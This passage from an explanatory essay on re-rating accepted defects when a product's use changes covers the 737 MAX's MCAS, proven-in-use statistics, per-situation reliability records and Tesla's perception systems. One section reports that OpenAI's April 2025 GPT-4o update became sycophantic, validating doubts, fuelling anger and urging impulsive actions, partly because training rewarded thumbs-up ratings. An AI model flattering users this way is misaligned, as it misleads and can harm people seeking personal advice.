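A better filter starts with the parts of the system connected to the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA stop accepting a single worst case as covering all failures and instead have manufacturers examine each function, each signal it receives and each phase of flight. The reviewers also found a gap in the rules for updated aircraft, which focused on the change and the "areas affected by the change". The MAX's changes had not affected the angle-of-attack sensor, so the sensor fell outside that description even though it could now affect MCAS. The reviewers proposed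 that the rules also cover areas that affect a change. An engineer following that advice would have traced MCAS back to its inputs and found a sensor whose errors had been rated for a different aircraft.

The FAA's (2022) summary of its MAX review lists these as separate safety issues: the single sensor, the repeated commands, MCAS's authority over the stabiliser, and the crew's recognition and response. Checking high-speed flight alone would not have resolved any of them.

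### When the users change

A rating can also become invalid without anyone changing the product. Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. The three-second reaction time came from an era when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. As automation became more reliable, pilots had less reason to watch it. Boeing didn't decide on either change, so no design review would have caught them.

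Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

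OpenAI's automated tests of the update covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Some specialists who talked to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers had to choose between the specialists' impressions and the favourable results, and they released the model.

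The favourable numbers were poor evidence about this defect. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a test of what users like can reward flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update. The user trial therefore shared a weakness with the training, much as Ariane's standby unit shared its software fault with the active one. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

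People had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Flattery matters more in such advice. A programmer who gets too much praise for faulty code will probably find out when the program fails. Someone the model encourages to act on an impulse may have nobody else checking the advice, and would find it hard to notice the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. If one in a thousand of them wanted such advice, that would be half a million people.

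The update made the defect itself worse, so the case is not a pure example of a changed context. OpenAI gives no figures for how much use for personal advice had grown, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of that growth from the effect of the update. Still, its response amounted to a re-rating. OpenAI had previously used its tests of hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It now promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process.

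These measures apply only when OpenAI launches something, so they would not catch a year of gradual change in how people use a model that stays the same. To catch that, the owner of a rating needs to measure use and set a threshold in advance. For example, if users sought personal advice in 2% of conversations when the team accepted a defect, the team could agree to rate the defect again if that share reached 4%. The drawback is that somebody has to classify private conversations, but without the measurement the team cannot know that its rating has expired.

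### Tracing a change through a safety case

After noticing a change, somebody still has to find every assumption it affects, which in a large safety case can mean searching hundreds of pages. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to automate part of this search. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a trained vision model for emergency braking. Factories differ in corridor width and vehicle speed, so a safety case that holds in one factory may fail in another.

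The safety case is a tree. At the top is the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which branches into narrower claims, and at the ends of the branches are pieces of evidence and assumptions. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers store the current model, the tree and the documents behind each piece of evidence. They turn each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurement or a logical formula where they can, and label it with tags such as "braking time" or "false positive".
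2. They watch for possible changes. These may come from published incident reports, new regulations, a new factory layout, or the vehicle's own monitoring of near-collisions and unfamiliar images.
3. When a change appears, they search the database for the relevant tags. The search highlights the evidence and assumptions that the change may affect, and the engineers or the software check whether each one is still true.
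4. If everything still holds, they update the stored values and close the task, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If something fails, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If that is impossible, people have to rebuild part of the argument.

The example concerns a defect that engineers had judged harmless. Sometimes the vision model sees an object that isn't there, and the vehicle brakes for nothing. The safety case treats this as a matter of performance, because whatever is driving behind should have room to stop. In simplified form, the formula is:

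if the gap behind ≥ the rear vehicle's braking distance, and the model reports a non-existent object, and the combined sensor data also indicate an object close ahead, then the gap stays above zero while the vehicle brakes

Suppose the vehicles behind need 1.5 metres to stop and always keep a gap of 2 metres, so the false alarms are harmless. The factory later buys heavier vehicles that need 3 metres but keep the same gap. The vision model hasn't changed, so a check limited to its accuracy would find nothing wrong. A search for "rear-agent" or "braking distance" would bring up the formula, and an engineer would see that a needless stop could now cause a collision.

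Automatic checking could also miss the problem in this example. The formula covers only what happens if the gap is large enough. With the new vehicles the gap is too small, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Software that tested only the whole formula could therefore report no fault. The engineers need to check the condition separately, as an assumption of use. Cheng and colleagues do describe the safe gap as an assumption, but the formula alone does not enforce it.

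A tag search also finds only what somebody thought to label, and engineers may label things according to the dangers they already know. In the paper's example, the camera system is changed to process more frames per second, which shortens the vehicle's stopping distance. More frames may also produce more false alarms, and a search for "braking" alone might miss the evidence about those. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that marks invalid evidence in red, but they did not measure how many affected items it finds or misses.

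On the MAX, a search of this kind could have linked the sensor to the assumption about pilots, provided that the assumption was in the database and tagged with the sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to false angle-of-attack readings, at least under certain conditions, and that Boeing had carried them over from previous aircraft without formally validating them. Boeing kept such assumptions in separate coordination sheets, outside its requirements management system, and the description of MCAS was spread over several documents, so a search tool would have been of little use until somebody brought this material together.

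### Questions that should force a re-rating

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the team should recalculate the severity. Often only one term of the formula needs a new value, and the grade may well stay the same.

1. Can the component now do more by its own output, because it can act further, faster or more often? The rise from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees is the plainest example.
2. Can it act in conditions where it used to stay off?
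3. Does something new act automatically on the output of an old component?
4. Is a safeguard missing that an earlier version had, such as the tanker's second sensor?
5. Can one failure now do what used to take two?
6. Does the rating rely on a person catching the error, and have that person's training, available time or other alarms changed? Removing the person altogether, as with a driverless car, is the extreme case.
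7. Do people use the product for something that was rare when the team rated the defect? A change of purpose may also bring new legal duties.
8. Has somebody retrained or updated the component, or changed what its training rewards?
9. Has a test, an incident or a tester's impression contradicted an assumption behind the rating?
10. Have many more people started to use it, raising the total harm?

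Teams may avoid asking whether a change voids a rating because a new assessment takes time and may delay a launch. The MAX offers good evidence of how this pressure can affect the way people describe a change. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, while still calling it MCAS internally. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS, and that employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS but objected to how it had done so. The description was accurate, since MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. The warning sign is that the employees chose it to avoid more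 scrutiny.

Another sign is a reassuring answer that nobody tests. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, a colleague answering a similar question wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. On both accident flights, MCAS kept operating despite faulty sensor data. Teams may also give a favourable number more weight than a specific worry, as OpenAI did when it put user trials ahead of its specialists' doubts.

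The person who approves a decision may also lack relevant information. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign, and found it difficult to tell whether Boeing's conduct over the manuals was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

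Outsiders rarely see emails like these, but they can compare version numbers. Boeing's safety assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, while the FAA certified Revision E. A reviewer could have asked about the two later revisions without knowing aerodynamics.

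## How much past evidence carries over to a new setting

A team that re-rates a defect needs to know how often the component will fail in its new setting, but usually has data only from the old one. A long record without failures in one setting does not prove that a component is safe in another. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes a claim that Loebl reviewed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company argued that its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

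A record of past operation is evidence of how often the software fails in the mix of situations where it ran, and that rate can change if the mix changes.

### Re-weighting a failure rate

A component's failure probability in a given context is an average over the situations it meets there:

failure probability in a context = the sum over all situations of (share of that situation × failure probability in it)

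Suppose a camera-based detector fails 1 time in 1,000 in glare and 1 time in 1,000,000 otherwise. Its owner moves it from a place where glare makes up 0.1% of operation to one where glare makes up 20%.

| Situation | Failure probability | Old share | Failures per million, old | New share | Failures per million, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| No glare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
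| Total | | 100% | about 2 | 100% | about 201 |

The overall failure rate rises from about 2 in a million to about 2 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase, even though the detector is the same. Fixing the detector's weakness in glare would also help more, preventing more than 99% of failures in the new setting compared with half in the old one.

The calculation assumes that glare is equally hard for the detector in both places. If the sun is lower in the new place, "glare" may need to be split into two situations. The result also leaves out the uncaught share, which would change if, for example, the new vehicle had no driver.

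Engineers can apply the same idea to the branches of a program. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives an example with three equally long pieces of code, one that always runs and two that are alternative branches. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other. If users then split their runs evenly, the upper bound on the program's failure rate rises about 17-fold, because the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often. If the testers had split their runs evenly, the bound would have stayed the same whichever branch users preferred. Balanced testing therefore gives some protection against a change of use, although Bishop thinks perfect balance is unlikely to be achievable in real programs.

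Bishop's method assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. Bishop concedes that this assumption can be challenged, because values that trigger the fault can become more common while the code runs just as often. This is roughly what happened on Ariane 5, where the unprotected conversion did the same work as on Ariane 4 but received larger numbers. The method would also be of little use for a typical neural network, which performs much the same calculations on every image. For these components, engineers have to define situations by the inputs instead of by how often each part of the code runs.

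### What a clean record proves

Engineers often don't know the failure probabilities, only that they have seen no failures. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

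Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. According to a table in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), an engineer needs 30,000 failure-free demands to claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. The rule also applies to operating time. If the reactor software had run at a single site for 50 years without failing, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 17 years.

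A clean record can mislead even when a product keeps doing the same job. The Therac-25 radiation machine is an example. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) estimated very roughly that the machines had given 50,000 treatments by the day before the first known overdose. That record gives an upper bound on the accident rate of 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000. By early 1987, on the same estimate, the machines had given another 50,000 treatments, with six accidents, which is 12 in 100,000, or twice the bound. If these figures are roughly right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because machines with that accident rate would complete 50,000 treatments without an accident only about once in 400 times. The risk may have grown as operators gained experience, because one of the software errors appeared only if somebody typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes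 within eight seconds, which took practice.

Suppose the hypothetical detector completes a million trials in its old setting without a failure, which would happen about one time in seven. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 in a million. That bound is correct for the old setting, where the true rate is 2 in a million, but the true rate in the new setting is 67 times the bound.

An engineer who had logged glare separately could do better. About 1,000 of the million trials took place in glare, so the bound for glare is only 3 in 1,000. With glare at 20% of operation, the bound for the new setting is 0.2 × 3/1,000, or 6 in 10,000, plus a negligible amount for the rest. This is 200 times weaker than the pooled bound, but the true rate does lie below it. (Combining two 95% bounds in this way guarantees only 90% confidence.)

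If none of the trials had taken place in glare, a detector that always failed in glare would have had the same record. The failure probability in the new setting could then be as high as about 20%, the proportion of cases there that involve glare, and no number of additional trials without glare would lower that limit.

Ariane 4's record had the same gap, since it contained no flights on Ariane 5's trajectory. Schäbe and Braband assume that the inertial unit worked on all 116 Ariane 4 flights, including some after Ariane 5's failure in 1996. Even that full record shows only that the unit's probability of failure was at most about 2.6% per flight, subject to statistical uncertainty. They say engineers still cut back on testing because the unit had worked before.

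Sometimes nobody knows that a situation is missing from the record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. GPS had presumably been available throughout the software's earlier operation, so nobody would have thought to log it as a condition.

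### The "proven in use" argument

The safety standards IEC 61508 (a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems) and ISO 26262 (for road vehicles) both accept a "proven in use" argument, in which a component's operating history replaces some of the evidence that its makers developed it to the standard. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the typical case as a component the user knows well but nobody has assessed under the standard. The end user remains responsible for making sure that the complete safety system meets the requirements.

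IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a component in continuous use, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, SIL 2 less than one in a million hours, and SIL 4 less than one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing that a component meets these limits takes 300,000, 3 million and 300 million failure-free hours. The last figure is more than 34,000 years, so a supplier would need thousands of units in service for years. A technical specification from IEC (2016) covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. Even SIL 2 may be impractical. Ladkin (2013) reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that most people discussing revisions to the standard thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the necessary quality.

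Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that ISO 26262, the car standard, requires only 70% confidence, so a claim of one failure in 10 million hours takes 12 million hours without a failure instead of 30 million. A component whose true failure rate was exactly at that limit would have a 30% chance of passing such a test.

Past operating hours count only under certain conditions. For IEC 61508, Cristal Standards (2026) lists a documented and stable history, an operating environment that matches the intended application, no significant design changes during the period, and a record of failures that have been classified and investigated. In practice, the environments may differ if engineers address the differences. Analog Devices cites a requirement for an impact analysis, but notes that the standard doesn't indicate which differences might matter. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety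 related system contain hardware and/or software* adds that if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way, a claim relies on analysis and testing.

Recording every failure is difficult. Analog Devices points out that backup components can hide failures, that users put up with software glitches without reporting them, and that units counted as running may be spares in storage. With a driverless car, it can be unclear whether there was a failure at all. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that makes the car brake. If the car then stays safe, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to tell whether it was necessary. The paper also finds that records that combine false alarms with missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them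 conservatively.

The ban on design changes is a particular problem for trained models. Schäbe and Braband say that fixing a bug in a component usually makes it a different component for statistical purposes. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, read IEC 61508's statistical guidance as covering only exactly the same software, "without any single change". Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, compared five ways to bring trained models within the standards. They called proven in use the cheapest and easiest, but it requires an identical program on an identical chip with a long history, perhaps a year or more, and it rules out retraining. A supplier that updates its model every few months would have to restart the record each time. For this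 reason, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls for field data traceable to a particular version of the system.

### How similar the two settings must be

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses a hypothetical temperature sensor to show what can go wrong. A hundred sensors have run for a total of somewhat over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, enough for SIL 1. They work in plants where the air is normally around 100°C. When something goes wrong, the air can briefly reach 500°C, and the operators then shut the plant down, inspect it and restart it. A new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day. These temperatures are within the sensor's specification, and an assessor decides that the new use is "sufficiently similar", which is all the standard's section on software requires.

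The supplier has also had to replace some chips, and the new ones produce more errors in harsh conditions. The software's error log is too small for repeated bursts of errors, so it overflows and the software crashes. In the older plants, a shutdown followed every burst and the restart cleared the log, much as restarting a Patriot battery reset its clock. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

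Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the old and new mixes of inputs must be identical for past evidence to carry over. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, which stops it from doing its normal job. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant. A customer then reproduces the old mix exactly, except that the maintenance combination occasionally occurs, and the software fails each time it does. Schäbe and Braband ask only for similar, representative environments. They want to keep the requirements to a minimum, provided that assessors make sure engineers meet them.

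The re-weighting formula can help settle this disagreement. Suppose a share d of operation moves into situations about which engineers know nothing. The component might always fail there, so its failure probability could rise by as much as d. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands, engineers would have to show that d is well below 1 in 100,000, which means the mix of situations must be practically identical. But if they have tested those situations separately and can show that the component fails there at most once in 1,000 demands, a shift of 0.1% of operation would add no more than 1 in a million to the failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood's demand is therefore reasonable when the history is a single pooled number, but stricter than necessary when engineers know the failure rate in each situation that has become more common.

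Ladkin and Littlewood themselves could not see how anyone would demonstrate an identical mix for something as complicated as an operating system. Assessors who applied this condition literally would have to discard nearly every record whenever a component moved to a new setting.

### Counting part of the old record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a compromise between reusing past evidence in full and discarding it. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They calculate how confident an assessor can be that it will fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of traffic events.

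The assessor begins with three beliefs:

- with 80% confidence, the failure probability in winter is at most 1 in 10,000;
- with 80% confidence, the same is true in summer;
- with 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief comes from comparing exposure to adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility. In the example, these make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

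Conservative Bayesian inference considers every probability distribution over the possible failure rates that fits the three beliefs, updates each with the clean scenarios from both seasons, and takes the lowest resulting confidence. That confidence is safe to use if the beliefs are right. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require the assessor to choose a single complete distribution, which few assessors could justify.

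With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each summer scenario is worth about eight winter ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, because the assessor's beliefs limit how much winter scenarios can add.

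The assessor began 80% confident that the summer failure rate was a tenth of what the claim allowed, and most of that final confidence came from this starting belief. An assessor using only the 3/n rule would need 3,000 summer scenarios without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

The method applies only if the vehicle stays the same; Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. It also depends on the belief that the new setting is no worse, which is often in doubt. Suppose the vehicle carries the detector that fails in glare. A team that counts only rain and darkness as adverse conditions will find summer milder, and may assign 90% confidence to "no worse" even though brighter days bring more glare. The calculation would then rest on a wrong assumption about the main hazard, despite being conservative in other respects.

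### Keeping a separate record for each situation

Another approach is to keep the evidence for each situation separate, so that engineers can re-weight it later. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do this for trained components. They divide operating conditions along dimensions such as rain, wind and time of day. With two values for each of these three, there are eight situations. For each one, their software counts successes and failures and estimates the success rate, with an uncertainty that shrinks as observations accumulate. Engineers can collect the data in "shadow mode", where the component runs in a real vehicle but its output has no effect.

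If it is uncertain which situation the vehicle is in, the software splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% chance that it is raining, one failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. The software then calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs, as in the detector example. An engineer who moves the component to a new setting can therefore keep the estimates and replace the frequencies of the situations.

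Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the true values. They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on a collection of driving images labelled with weather and time of day. The results for detecting people include these:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
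| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The pooled rate of 65% barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of nearly 25,000 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. The raw rate there is 23%, but the method moves estimates from small samples towards 50%. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by their shares in the test images, they got the same 65%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty.

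The advantage should appear when the mix changes, which Herd and colleagues did not test. Suppose a harbour shuttle meets half of its pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk and half on clear days. Its expected detection rate is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 65%, or 45%. The foggy rate comes from only 22 people, so its standard 95% interval runs from about 10% to 43%, which puts the shuttle's overall rate between about 38% and 54%. The true range is probably wider, since people in the same image share the same fog. Even so, the operator has enough evidence to keep the shuttle out of fog until someone collects more images.

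Keeping a separate record for each situation requires much more data. Ten dimensions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, most of them with few observations or none. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates a 33% detection rate for that situation, mostly because it starts by assuming 50%. Labelling errors also distort estimates most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly.

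The counts also weight all misses equally, although missing a pedestrian just ahead is far more serious than missing one in the distance. Old observations keep their full weight, so engineers who retrain the detector would have to decide which counts to discard. The overall figure also leaves out any condition that nobody has listed, just as a table for the software that stopped near a GPS jammer would have left out jamming.

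## Driver-assistance perception reused in driverless cars

Tesla and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, both want to use much of the same perception technology in cars that a driver supervises and in cars with no driver. The technology makes the same errors in both, but far more of them may go uncaught without a driver. Engineers can adjust a driver-assistance system's past failure rate for new weather or traffic, but the system's record also depends on the drivers who were watching it.

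A perception system, or "stack", turns sensor data into a description of the road. Cameras, and in some cars radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), supply new data many times a second. A detector, usually a trained model, marks the vehicles and people in each frame. A tracker links these detections over time, so a car that disappears for a frame or two stays in the description. Planning software uses the description to determine when to steer and brake. If the detector misses a stopped truck in enough frames, the planner treats the road as clear, and only the driver can prevent a crash.

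### How ISO 26262 allows for the driver

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for dangerous malfunctions, includes the driver in its risk classification. Engineers take a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how common the driving situation is. E4 means that it takes up more than 10% of driving time.
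- Controllability describes whether someone can avert the harm. At C1 at least 99% of people would manage it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that. C0 is for events that people can control in general.

The three grades together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. Below A is "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the worst severity, S3, the levels are:

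| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 (over 10% of driving time) | B | C | D |
| E3 (1–10%) | A | B | C |
| E2 (under 1%) | QM | A | B |
| E1 (very rare) | QM | QM | A |

Suppose a fault stops a car from braking for slower traffic on a motorway. The crash could kill (S3), and the situation is common (E4). If nearly every driver would notice and brake, the event is rated C1 and the level is B. Without a driver, the rating becomes C3 and the level rises to D. For a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time, the same change raises the level from QM to B, so a part that needed no special safety process now needs one.

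Removing the driver doesn't always make an event C3, because the standard also counts other people's reactions. If a driverless car brakes for no reason, the driver behind may still stop in time. But somebody has to make that argument again for each event. A supplier that developed a camera to level B assuming an attentive driver also has to tell the buyer about that assumption.

The letters are also a crude measure of how much safety the driver provided. A driver who catches 99% of failures and one who catches 99.99% both count as C1, though the first misses a hundred times as many. Going from B to D makes the standard's target for random hardware failures ten times stricter, but removing a driver who caught 99.9% of failures would let a thousand times as many through. A function already at level D, as steering often is, has no higher level to move to.

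### Limitations that are not malfunctions

Low sun can dazzle a working camera, and a working detector can fail to recognise an overturned truck. ISO 21448, whose first full edition appeared in 2022, covers such limitations under the term "functional insufficiencies".

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers can improve the sensors or software, restrict where the function works, or hand control to the driver. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation, and driving on test tracks and public roads until they have enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

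Handing control to the driver is the simplest of these measures, since it requires little more than a way to detect the problem and an alarm. A driverless car must respond to the same glare by slowing down, stopping somewhere safe or not driving in such conditions. Each of these requires the car to detect early enough that its perception is impaired.

### The 2016 crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S traveling at 74 mph hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went underneath the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed, partly with Mobileye's technology.

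The car's collision warning and automatic braking used a camera and a radar. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), these systems were meant to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The cruise control could also brake for something the camera couldn't classify, but only if both sensors detected it. The car's data contain no sign that it identified the truck, and it neither warned the driver nor slowed down.

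The two companies explained this differently in statements in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*. Mobileye said that the industry designed automatic braking of that generation for rear-end collisions, and that its own products would not detect vehicles turning across the car's path until 2018. Tesla replied that since January 2016 its own software had been able to brake for any obstruction if the camera and the radar agreed. It said the trailer's side was high and white, and its radar signature was much like an overhead sign's. So Tesla, unlike Mobileye, treated the truck as something the system could have braked for.

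Official findings are closer to Mobileye's account. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their braking systems, and none had designed one to stop for crossing traffic. It also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the Tesla had performed as designed. The industry was selling cars with this limitation and relying on drivers to make up for it. After the crash, Tesla said that Autopilot "still requires the driver to remain alert", as quoted by WRAL TechWire.

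An alert driver probably would have reacted in time. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. But Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. Hands on the wheel are a rough sign of attention at best, since a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel, but this driver did nothing in the last 1 minute 51 seconds. An engineer who had run tests with drivers who expected a truck would have rated the situation easily controllable, the same mistake Boeing made with its test pilots.

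The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car driver for relying too much on Autopilot. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him go so long without paying attention. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps, where trucks don't normally turn across the traffic. The software didn't enforce this, and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on the highway where the crash happened, which had crossings. Tesla had therefore stated both conditions that made the limitation tolerable, an attentive driver and no crossing traffic, but left drivers to meet them. In September 2016 it shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, and made the car switch off automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings.

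Mobileye had by then ended its partnership with Tesla. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, complained that Tesla was pushing the limits of safety with a system that could not handle every possible crash situation (Reuters, *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together*, 2016).

### Why a second sensor doesn't always help

The Florida car had two kinds of sensor, but it used the second to confirm the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each independently miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. A car that brakes only if both detect the obstacle misses about 2 in 1,000, which is worse than either sensor alone. A car that brakes if either detects it misses 1 in a million.

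Manufacturers have good reason to require that both sensors agree before the car brakes. If either sensor could stop the car alone, the car would brake needlessly for the false alarms of both. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made a related argument for using cameras alone. When sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to rely on, and Musk thinks this ambiguity makes the car less safe. Sensors do conflict, but a car that uses only cameras relies on them even when they are wrong.

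Needless braking is a defect that has been judged minor in cars with a supervising driver. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. A driver can usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Nobody on board a driverless car can do this, so NHTSA's conclusion may not apply to driverless cars.

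### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

When Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021, it also introduced software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this software works in Full Self-Driving (FSD), Autopilot's more advanced successor, which still requires supervision.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One person died in these crashes and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its vision had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. Investigators found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's records, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

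Tesla started work on an improved version of the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes, but "affected" doesn't necessarily mean "prevented". In April 2025 Tesla announced a way of processing raw camera signals, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminated the problem with glare. As of March 2026 NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the new warning software or which cars had it.

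In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the new stage covers 3.2 million vehicles. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. Some of these questions would be useful to anybody who had to re-rate the defect:

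- How far can the system detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare?
- How much time passes between the appearance of an obstruction, its detection and the warning?
- Which visibility problems can the system not recognise at all?
- Why did Tesla change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?
- How many miles has the fleet driven each month in each mode?

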